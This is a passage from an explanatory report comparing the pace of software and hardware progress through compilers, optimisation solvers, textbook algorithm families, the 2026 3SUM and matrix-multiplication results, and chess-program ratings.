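Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, are closer to Gates's view. They argue that sustained exponential growth seems to be unique to computing because a chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts. Shrinking each part's length and width to 0.71 times their previous size halves its area, so twice as many parts fit on the chip and can carry out twice as many steps of computation. Engineers can then repeat the process. Cars have no such parts. Six doublings in fuel efficiency would have taken the best car of 2017 to about 1,600 miles per gallon, and nobody knows how to achieve that.

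Denning and Lewis add that whole computer systems and their markets have to grow exponentially too. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and only a growing market can pay for it.

Technologies can improve exponentially without having parts that shrink. Polyester fibre has no such parts, yet its cost fell by 11 per cent a year for 12 years. The narrower claim, that fast exponential improvement depends on shrinking parts, holds up well. The five fastest improvers in Farmer and Lafond's data were DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. Polyester fibre came next, at a third of the pace of laser diodes. Engineers kept shrinking the identical spots in which hard disks store data, and sequencing machines came to run millions of tiny identical reactions side by side.

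Software has no part that can keep shrinking. Programmers make a program more efficient by removing unnecessary steps, and a trick that removes half of the steps will rarely remove half of the rest. The nearest thing to shrinking is storing the numbers inside a neural network less precisely, but going from 32 bits per number to one allows only five halvings. Developers can keep adding more of the identical units that make up a neural network, but this takes more compute and so counts as hardware's contribution.

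In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accordingly expected that once transistors stop shrinking, gains from software, algorithms and chip design would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Denning and Lewis's reason therefore neither supports nor rules out a Moore's law for software. Training image-recognition networks became far more efficient after AlexNet without any part shrinking, so something else must have driven that progress.

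### Dennard scaling and a change of cause

Even for chips, shrinking transistors stopped bringing all the benefits it once had. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to make transistors smaller while keeping power per unit of area constant. This method, known as Dennard scaling, let engineers fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, put the growth in processor performance at 40 to 50 per cent a year over three decades.

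The method then failed because current leaked in very small transistors and produced more heat than Dennard's rule allowed. Clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 billion cycles per second. If the old trend had continued, they would have passed 400 billion by 2017.

The number of components kept doubling, and chip makers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. A program gains from this only if programmers can divide its work between the cores. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had derived the limit in 1967:

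speed-up = 1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that has to run in sequence, and *n* is the number of cores. If *p* is 10 per cent, 64 cores make the program 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Programs that do the same thing to large amounts of data mostly avoid this limit, because the programmer can give each core its own share of the data.

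Extrapolating all these trends from 2000 would have predicted the number of components correctly but overestimated clock speed by a factor of more than a hundred. Total computing power kept growing exponentially, but that growth came to depend partly on programmers rewriting their software. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that its cause has stayed the same.

### Forecasting from AI trends in 2026

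Forecasters still cite Moore's law to support extrapolating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions it as a case where extrapolation worked reasonably well, but warns that the method assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Moore's law is also famous because it lasted, so it makes extrapolation look more reliable than it generally is. The shape of the AI trend is itself in dispute. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data that others had read as exponential.

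*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) looks at progress within long trends, using catalogue records of 1.74 million electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it tracked the best products on sale each year and counted a rise of more than about 26 per cent as a substantial advance. About 78 per cent of the periods of substantial advance lasted a single year. The high threshold leaves out small, steady gains, so this doesn't mean that all progress came in jumps. The jumps were hard to predict. Across 204 capabilities, forecasts that also used data on the range of products and competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts based on the past record alone.

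Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found a similar pattern in 6,700 tasks from nine fields, including 385 tasks in AI. New records came in bursts separated by long plateaus, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. They explain this with a model in which an occasional fresh start competes with many small refinements of the best existing solution. One refinement leads to others until further gains are hard to find. Because bursts lead to more bursts and stalls to more stalls, tasks in the same field diverge widely.

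Yin and Wang measured the waits in attempts, not years, so a field that keeps increasing its attempts can get through a long plateau quickly. Their result is still a problem for the argument from exponential software, because that argument depends on predicting when one particular capability will arrive. An average over hundreds of tasks can rise smoothly while some of them stall for years.

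## Compilers and optimisation solvers: two kinds of program with very different rates

To find out how much of a speed-up comes from software, an experimenter can run the old and new versions of a program on the same machine, with the same problems. Neither Kurzweil's speech recognisers nor Lanier's file indexer went through such a test. Suppose the old version takes 100 seconds on a modern machine and the new one takes 10. Software has then made the work ten times as fast. If the old version took 2,000 seconds on the machines of its own day, hardware has added a factor of 20, and the two multiply:

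total speed-up = hardware gain × software gain = 20 × 10 = 200

Few programs have a record of this kind, partly because old versions often won't run on new machines, but compilers and optimisation solvers do. Compilers take decades to double in performance, while solvers doubled about once a year for a period.

### Compilers

A compiler translates a program from the language its programmer used into the chip's instructions. An optimising compiler also changes the program so that it runs faster but gives the same results. If a loop multiplies the same two numbers a million times, the compiler can move the multiplication out of the loop and do it once. It can also delete steps whose results nothing uses and keep frequently used values in the chip's fastest memory.

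In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He estimated that programs ran about four times as fast with optimisation switched on as with it off, and that people had been working on optimisation for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, so each took 18 years. The rule was partly a joke about the 18-month doubling time often quoted for Moore's law.

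Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tried the experiment on 17 standard benchmark programs. Eight work mainly with whole numbers, including a Go player, a file compressor and a Perl interpreter, and the other nine do scientific calculations. He measured the unoptimised speeds himself and took the optimised speeds from the manufacturer's best published results for a nearly identical workstation. Optimisation made the whole-number programs 3.3 times as fast on average and the scientific ones 8.1 times. Over the 45 years since research on optimisation began in 1955, those gains amount to a doubling every 26 years for the whole-number programs and every 15 years for the scientific ones.

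Scott's test compares two compiler settings rather than compilers from two dates. The ratio may understate progress since 1955, because his compiler used some techniques for producing good code even with optimisation off. If the compilers of the 1950s already optimised a little, the ratio overstates progress. For the scientific programs, he also took the unoptimised speeds from a different product, the free GNU compiler, so part of the factor of 8.1 may be due to the difference between the two products.

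In a 2022 blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, the graphics programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compiled his own library for processing 3D models with the 2010 and 2020 versions of Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++. Proebsting's rule predicts a 50 per cent gain over that period. Of the twelve algorithms he timed at the usual optimisation setting, ten ran faster with the new compiler and two ran about 5 per cent slower. The average gain was 13 per cent, or a doubling about every 60 years. Kapoulkine had already tuned this code by hand, which left the compiler less to improve, and he spent only an evening on the test. A compiler that starts further behind can gain much more. One small program ran 16 times as fast in the 2021 version of the language Racket as in the version from 17 years earlier, a doubling every 4.3 years.

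The new Clang took more than twice as long to compile code, so the software had got worse if measured by its own speed instead of the speed of the code it produced. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was slowing down faster than hardware was speeding up, an observation now called Wirth's law. He blamed features that customers didn't need. Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law" is much the same complaint.

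Wirth's law is a reason to check which programs researchers measure. They rerun programs that do a fixed job for people who care about speed, so their results will tend to leave out software that has slowed down.

Proebsting thought there was little to gain from compilers. *The Least Important Open Problem in Programming Languages* (jjwiseman, 2005) quotes a presentation in which he wrote that "algorithms and design make the big difference". A compiler mostly keeps the programmer's method and makes each step faster, whereas the people who write solvers can change the method. If a method takes a million unnecessary steps, a compiler usually can't detect that a different method would avoid them.

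### What a solver does

A solver finds the best plan that stays within given limits. Imagine a workshop that makes desks and bookcases. A desk earns $50 and needs six hours of work and one sheet of wood. A bookcase earns $40 and needs four hours and two sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets a week. With *x* desks and *y* bookcases, the problem is:

maximise 50*x* + 40*y*

subject to 6*x* + 4*y* ≤ 24, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6, and *x*, *y* ≥ 0

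This is a linear program, because every term is a quantity multiplied by a fixed number. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. Here that corner is three desks and one and a half bookcases, which earns $210. The simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Interior-point methods, which became practical after 1984, go through the inside of the shape instead.

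A mixed-integer program is a problem in which some quantities, such as the number of bookcases to make, must be whole numbers. Rounding a fractional solution often gives the wrong answer. In one example, rounding down gives three desks and one bookcase, which earn $190, but four desks and no bookcases earn $200. Solvers find the best answer by branching, which means splitting the problem into cases. They solve one linear program with at most one bookcase, which can earn at most $207, and another with at least two, which can earn at most $180. They then split the first case into at most three desks ($190) and at least four ($200). No remaining case can beat $200, so the search ends after five linear programs, counting the original one.

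Fifty yes-or-no decisions have about a million billion combinations. Most progress in mixed-integer solvers has come from searching fewer of them. One important technique, the cutting plane, adds a constraint that excludes fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

### The 43-million-fold gain

The best-known evidence for fast software progress is a box in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by advisers to the US president. It reports an example from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving a certain production-planning model, a linear program, would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. There are 43 million minutes in 82 years. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Over 15 years, the doubling times are:

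hardware: 15 ÷ log₂(1,000) = 15 ÷ 10.0 = 1.5 years

algorithms: 15 ÷ log₂(43,000) = 15 ÷ 15.4 = 1.0 year

The figures appear to come from Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX and later headed its rival Gurobi. In slides titled *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), he describes running three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz computer, using a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version an hour and a half, and the 2003 version 59 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so somebody probably calculated the 82-year figure without running the model on a 1988 computer.

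The factor of 43,000 was measured on the same machine, and the solver version tested between the first and last makes it better evidence than two endpoints would be. The solver became about 480 times as fast in the first nine years and 91 times as fast in the next six, close to one doubling a year in both periods. But this result comes from a single production-planning model. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports average speedups between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The speedup on the production-planning model was therefore about 13 times the average for algorithms. On average, algorithms doubled in speed every 1.4 years and machines every 1.5 years, so software improved only slightly faster.

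Before this burst of progress, in the mid-1980s, the simplex algorithm had been worked on for nearly 40 years, and most experts expected no further large gains. Interior-point methods then became a serious competitor to simplex, and developers also found much better versions of simplex. Bixby's slides *Linear Programming* (2022) report no significant improvement in the algorithms from 2004 until about 2015, followed by a threefold gain on large models in seven years. Forecasting a plateau in the 1980s or continued rapid gains in 2004 would therefore have been wrong.

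### Two answers from the same pair of solvers

For mixed-integer problems, Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical machines with 1,892 real models. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average gains, which gave a total speedup of 29,000 times. A single release in 1998 contributed more than a factor of ten, because the CPLEX team added as many as it could of the useful ideas mathematicians had published over the previous 30 years. Commercial solvers had used almost none of them until then.

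*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi, another mathematician, compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and got an average gain of only 68-fold. Lodi's figure implies a doubling every 2.6 years, compared with every 1.1 years for Bixby's.

Most of this gap probably comes from how each of them handled problems that a solver failed to finish. Both stopped every run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. In Lodi's tests, the 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of the problems within that limit. If an unfinished run counts as 30,000 seconds, the old solver looks much faster than it was, so 68 is too low. Bixby left a problem out of each comparison unless at least one of the two versions could solve it. A hard problem therefore entered his calculation only when some version first solved it, often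 with a large jump in speed, and earlier versions that showed no improvement on it did not lower the average. This could make the product too high.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* adds that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large gains, although the time limit tended to understate them. It also notes that his trend is smooth partly because it averages many problems of different difficulty.

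### Progress since 2001

Koch and colleagues measured how much both kinds of solver improved over the next two decades. They ran three solvers from 2000 to 2003 and up to five newer ones on the same modern desktop computer, then compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. Among the problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, algorithms had become about nine times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones.

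Koch and colleagues measured hardware separately, using a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed in 20 years. Their slides give the times for 16 problems. An 870 MHz Pentium III took 1,146 seconds on average and the modern computer took 56, so the modern computer was about 20 times as fast. When other work kept its remaining cores busy, the modern computer took 121 seconds, and the hardware gain fell to a factor of about nine.

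The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Test | Period | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500-fold | 1.0 year |
| Linear: average for CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 1.4 years |
| Linear: best solvers of each date | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer: CPLEX, version by version | 1991–2007 | 29,000-fold | 1.1 years |
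| Mixed-integer: CPLEX, oldest against newest | 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 2.6 years |
| Mixed-integer: best solvers of each date | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 3.5 years |

Hardware progress also slowed, from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 4.6 years. Since 2001, algorithms have contributed more than hardware to speedups on mixed-integer problems, but less on linear ones.

The comparison across periods is imperfect. The production-planning model is a single case, and Bixby's starting point was the first release of one product, which had grown out of a program for teaching. Koch and colleagues started from the best of three mature products, which makes a large gain harder. Their averages also exclude every problem that only the new solvers could finish, where progress was probably greatest. But other choices favour the new solvers, which developers had tuned on many of the same test problems.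 The new solvers could also use eight cores at once, so a little of the "software" gain depends on hardware that nobody had in 2001.

The slowdown in linear programming is still hard to doubt, because Bixby reports it too. For mixed-integer programming, the evidence conflicts. Studies summarised by Koch and colleagues found a 12-fold gain in CPLEX from 1997 to 2002 but only a 4.7-fold gain over the next ten years. Bixby's figures for Gurobi show a 43-fold gain from 2009 to 2017, again calculated by multiplying the gains of successive versions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total gain since the early 2000s, including hardware, at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Over 24 years, that is a doubling every 1.2 to 2.4 years.

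A lack of effort is unlikely to explain any slowdown. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several companies that have entered the market since 2019, including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of their solvers already rank among the best. Koch and colleagues say that solvers still improve with every release, but that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems.

### Problems that the old solvers could not finish

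All these averages leave out what Koch and colleagues consider the greatest progress. A standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems includes 149 that none of the old solvers could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve these. The speed-up on them can't be calculated, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

Counting each failure as the full time limit makes the average gain on the whole set depend on the limit chosen, even though the solvers are the same. The gain is 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with 24 hours. Some benchmarks count a failure as ten times the limit, which would raise the figure to 1,647-fold. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold gain and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

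The unfinished problems also show that faster hardware is a poor substitute for better algorithms. Raising the time limit from two hours to 24, which is equivalent to using a computer 12 times as fast, let the old solvers finish only 14 more problems. In the worst case, each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the search, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more decisions. A new cutting plane, however, may remove most of the search. One problem took an old solver 28,354 branches and 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new solver on the modern computer needed a single branch and less than three seconds.

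Effective compute, which multiplies hardware gains by software gains, is therefore a poor measure here. New solvers are 50 times faster on problems the old ones could already solve, but giving an old solver 50 times as much compute would not let it solve what a new one can. Five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved in 2022, despite a great deal of effort and progress in both hardware and software.

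Counting solved problems avoids the missing ratios. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes such a test for SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so 20 years of software progress had helped about as much as 20 years of hardware progress. For mixed-integer programming, Bixby uses his multiplied speed-ups to estimate that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2017 machine.

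### Solvers on graphics processors

In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once and are used to train AI models. Simplex and interior-point methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations, and this work is hard to divide into many equal parts. Newer solvers for linear programs use a method that avoids solving these systems. In the workshop example, it would start with a rough plan and a price for each hour and each sheet of wood. If the plan uses too much wood, the method raises the price of wood and shifts the plan towards products that need less. It repeats this many thousands of times, but each repetition takes little computation because it involves little more than multiplying a table of numbers by a list.

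Companies have adopted the idea quickly. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) lists five products that now offer it on graphics processors, including Gurobi. Whether it is faster depends heavily on the problem. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five such solvers with Gurobi. On one problem, Gurobi took 1,862 seconds and the slowest of the five took less than six seconds. On another, Gurobi took 413 seconds, the fastest of the five took three and a half hours, and the other four had not finished after five hours.

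The companies' own tests also gave conflicting results. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA found its solver faster than a leading conventional one on 60 per cent of the problems that both solved, and 5,000 times as fast on one of them. NVIDIA accepted fairly rough answers, which suits the new method. Gurobi found that conventional solvers still did better on most of its own test problems.

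These solvers are also improving quickly. Version 0.4.0 of the program described in *cuPDLPx* (2025) is about three times as fast as version 0.1.0. Both versions run on the same kind of chip, so hardware doesn't explain the difference. Comparing them with the solvers of 2001 is much harder, because the old programs can't run on a graphics processor and the new method loses most of its advantage on an ordinary chip. The measured software gain therefore depends on which machine the experimenter chooses, and no single number separates it from the hardware gain.

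## Textbook algorithms: 113 problem families compared

Compilers and solvers improved at such different rates that neither represents software in general. Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the 43-million-fold solver improvement was only one example, and measured a much wider sample.

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Sherry and Thompson used the courses of 20 leading computer science departments to choose 11 subfields, from cryptography to bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They used these 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families, each consisting of algorithms for the same problem. One family contains 18 ways to sort a list by comparing its items. They kept only algorithms guaranteed to find an exact answer. They counted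 a new algorithm as an improvement if its running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

### How running time grows with problem size

Suppose a shop has a list of its daily profits and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. This is the maximum subarray problem. The obvious method is to add up the run for every possible first and last day. With *n* days there are about *n*²/2 runs, and adding up each one takes up to *n* steps, so the work grows in proportion to *n*³. This growth rate is called the algorithm's asymptotic complexity and is written O(*n*³), ignoring fixed multipliers and smaller terms.

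A better method lengthens each run one day at a time and adds only the new day's value to the previous total, which takes about *n*² steps. The best method goes through the list once, in about *n* steps. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest total so far. The table assumes a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Growth rate | Steps for *n* = 1,000 | Time | Steps for *n* = 1,000,000 | Time |
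|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 1 billion | 1 second | 1 billion billion | 32 years |
| *n*² | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| *n* log₂ *n* | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 20 million | 20 milliseconds |
| *n* | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1 million | 1 millisecond |

Replacing the first method with the last makes a search over 1,000 days a million times as fast, and a search over a million days a trillion times as fast. The gain therefore depends on the problem size, so nobody can state it as a single number without choosing a size.

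Some algorithms scale far worse than *n*³. If the number of steps doubles with each extra item, a problem with 100 items takes about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years on the same computer. In 31 per cent of the families, the number of steps in the first known algorithm grew exponentially or faster.

### Half the families barely improved

For each family, Sherry and Thompson divided the steps that the first algorithm needs by the steps that the best one needs, and converted the ratio into an average yearly rate. They compared this with the speed of processors on a standard benchmark. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a version of the survey with 128 families, put the hardware gain at 50,000-fold since 1978, which is roughly 32 per cent a year. The results for the 110 families whose algorithms they could compare were:

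| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family | Doubling time of the median family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The median family improved faster than hardware only on problems of about a trillion items or more. But few families are close to the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

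That 14 per cent consists of families that went from exponential growth to something like *n*³ or better. Their yearly rates are hard to interpret, for much the same reason as the solver problems that old programs could not finish. If the old method would have taken trillions of years, nobody would have run it, and the size of the speed-up depends almost entirely on the *n* chosen. In these families, better algorithms made an impossible calculation possible, which no realistic amount of extra hardware would have done.

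### Rare jumps and smooth averages

The maximum subarray family shows how uneven progress can be. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with an *n*³ method and soon found an *n*² one. Michael Shamos reached *n* log *n* within two years, and Joseph Kadane reached *n* in 1982. Nobody has improved the growth rate since. For a list of a million numbers, the whole trillion-fold gain came in those first five years. Averaged over the 42 years to 2019, that is a doubling almost every year, even though there was no gain in the last 37. The family's three improvements are also more than usual, as the average family in the survey has had only 1.44 since its first algorithm.

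Averaging over many families can turn such jumps into a smooth exponential. Sherry and Thompson estimate that an *n*³ family has a 1.55 per cent chance each year of moving to *n*². For problems with a million items, that move makes the algorithm a million times faster, which is about 20 doublings. In a collection of 1,000 such families, 15 or 16 would jump in a typical year, and the average speed (taken on logarithms) would rise by 20 × 0.0155, or 0.31 doublings a year. The average would therefore double about every three years, at least until many of the families had jumped. Each family, however, would typically go decades without improving and then improve a millionfold at once. As with the records that Yin and Wang studied, the smooth average would be of little use for predicting when any one family will jump.

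The pace of discovery has also varied. In the version with 128 families, Sherry and Thompson count 25 new families in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 30 per cent of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, or turned to approximate methods. Some algorithms may also be impossible to improve further.

### Limits of the measure

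Ignoring fixed multipliers can make a new algorithm look better than it is. If one method takes *n*² steps and another takes 1,000*n*, the second has the better growth rate but is slower for any list shorter than 1,000 items. Sherry and Thompson checked for this by counting the steps, including multipliers, of the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families. The gains were almost the same as when multipliers were ignored. They could not count the steps for the other families, though, and they warn that complicated algorithms may be harder to count and more likely to have large multipliers. Their example is fast matrix multiplication, where the multipliers are so large that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors.

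The survey also measures each algorithm on its worst possible input, which can hide large practical gains. Quicksort, a popular way to sort a list, takes about *n*² steps in the worst case, no better than the much cruder BubbleSort. But on a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons, while BubbleSort makes about 500 billion. Similarly, solvers for mixed-integer programs became about 50 times as fast between 2001 and 2020, but their worst case is still exponential, and the survey counts a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement. It also leaves out approximate answers, savings in memory, and methods that divide the same work among several processors. So it covers only a small part of what programmers mean by better software, and provides almost no evidence about AI methods, which rarely guarantee an exact answer.

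In some families the growth rate can't improve, because mathematicians have proved a lower bound on the number of steps. Any method for the maximum subarray problem has to read all *n* numbers, so Kadane's growth rate is the best possible. Sorting by comparison has a less obvious limit. A list of 1,000 different items can be in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and each comparison can at best rule out half of those that remain. Some lists therefore need at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. Merge sort, another of the 18 sorting methods, never needs more than 8,977, so no comparison method can reduce the worst case by more than about 5 per cent.

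But a lower bound applies only to the kind of method that the proof covers. Counting sort, for example, makes no comparisons. It counts how often each value occurs and then writes the values out in order, which takes about 4*n* steps if the values come from a small enough range. A forecaster who relies on a proven limit therefore has to check that nobody can avoid it by changing the method or slightly changing the problem.

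### The 3SUM result of October 2026

For many problems, researchers had failed for decades to find a faster algorithm but had not proved that none existed. The best-known example is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches for two others that cancel it. The search starts at both ends of the list and moves inwards, moving up from the low end if the sum is too small and down from the high end if it is too large. For a list of *n* numbers, each search takes about *n* steps, so the total is about *n*². Researchers had found only slight improvements, and many assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They used this assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems were hard too.

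*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. It also reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. An internal research model at the AI company Anthropic discovered the key algorithm in a session with no human input, after an employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm. Anthropic's AI also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

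The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer matter. A method from 1982 splits such a multiplication into a tree of smaller ones, and the new algorithm skips the branches that don't contribute to those entries. Researchers had already found ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this task, mostly to show that the task must be hard. These conversions, called reductions, now turn a fast method for the task into fast methods for dozens of other problems.

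The theoretical importance is therefore great, but the saving is tiny. For a million numbers, the ratio of old steps to new ones, before constant factors, is:

1,000,000² ÷ 1,000,000^1.9992 = 1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.011

This saves about 1 per cent. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because they leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". On any list that a computer could store, the textbook method is almost certainly faster.

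Others soon improved the exponents. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) reached 1.965 for 3SUM with a much simpler method in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, and *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (2026) gives 1.9203. For shortest paths, Saha and Ye (2026) reached 2.9964 in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, and Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026) reached 2.9930 in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*.

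| Problem | Source | Exponent | Gain over the textbook method at *n* = 1,000,000, before constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 1.9992 | 1.01-fold |
| 3SUM | Chan and colleagues | 1.965 | 1.6-fold |
| 3SUM | *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* | 1.9203 | 3.0-fold |
| Shortest paths | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.9995 | 1.01-fold |
| Shortest paths | Saha and Ye | 2.9964 | 1.05-fold |
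| Shortest paths | Essayag and Zabokritskiy | 2.9930 | 1.10-fold |

By the survey's measure, then, 3SUM made a threefold gain within weeks, after decades with almost none. The practical gain is probably still zero. Even if the algorithm with exponent 1.9203 had a constant factor only 100 times that of the textbook method, it would not be faster until the list had about 10²⁵ numbers. Chan and colleagues write that their own method "may not be too practical either". Essayag and Zabokritskiy's method checks the input size and uses its fast routine only on extremely large inputs.

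The best proven exponent for matrix multiplication dropped suddenly in the same month. Volker Strassen had reduced it from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work had brought it to about 2.371. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is possible but gave no explicit algorithm, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), which supplies one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's results, notes that the original proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning no size at which the method would beat existing methods. A further drop may need new ideas, since *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients in its own proof of the bound can get below 2.25.

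A great discovery can therefore occur without a large efficiency gain, and vice versa. The solver CPLEX became more than ten times as fast in 1998, mainly by adopting ideas that mathematicians had already published. That year would rank far above October 2026 by gains in program speed, but far below it by number of breakthroughs.

The 3SUM result also shows that a long plateau is weak evidence of a limit. The exponent had stayed at 2 for decades, even though the multiplication method behind the new algorithm dates from 1982. Chan and colleagues think people could have found a faster algorithm earlier, because experts in one area already knew the main idea of their simpler version and experts in another might have worked out the rest. But they say they would not have seriously tried this approach without the AI's more complicated solution.

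## Chess programs: how the choice of scale changes the trend

A new sorting algorithm gives the same answer as the old one, only sooner. A new chess program plays better moves, so measuring its progress takes a scale for quality as well as one for speed. Chess players have had such a scale for over half a century, the rating system that Arpad Elo designed for human tournaments. It turns the gap between two ratings, D, into a prediction:

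odds for the stronger player = 10^(D/400)

expected score = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A rating lead of 100 points gives odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, and an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of 91 per cent. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

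### A straight line for over thirty years

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in close to a straight line, although computing capacity and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially. He concluded that exponential inputs had produced only linear gains.

A longer record supports him. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tracked chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while the computing power the programs used grew by 38 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 242 more points. They found the same pattern in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in compute improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree.

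A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, then judges the positions it reaches. If each side always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. Multiplying the compute by a fixed amount therefore adds only a fixed number of moves to the depth. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a sixfold increase in speed adds one move. In an experiment from the 1970s, each extra move added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones.

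Felten used the chess graph to argue against an intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine's rate of self-improvement would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. He thought this was plausible but didn't claim to know.

### The same line on three scales

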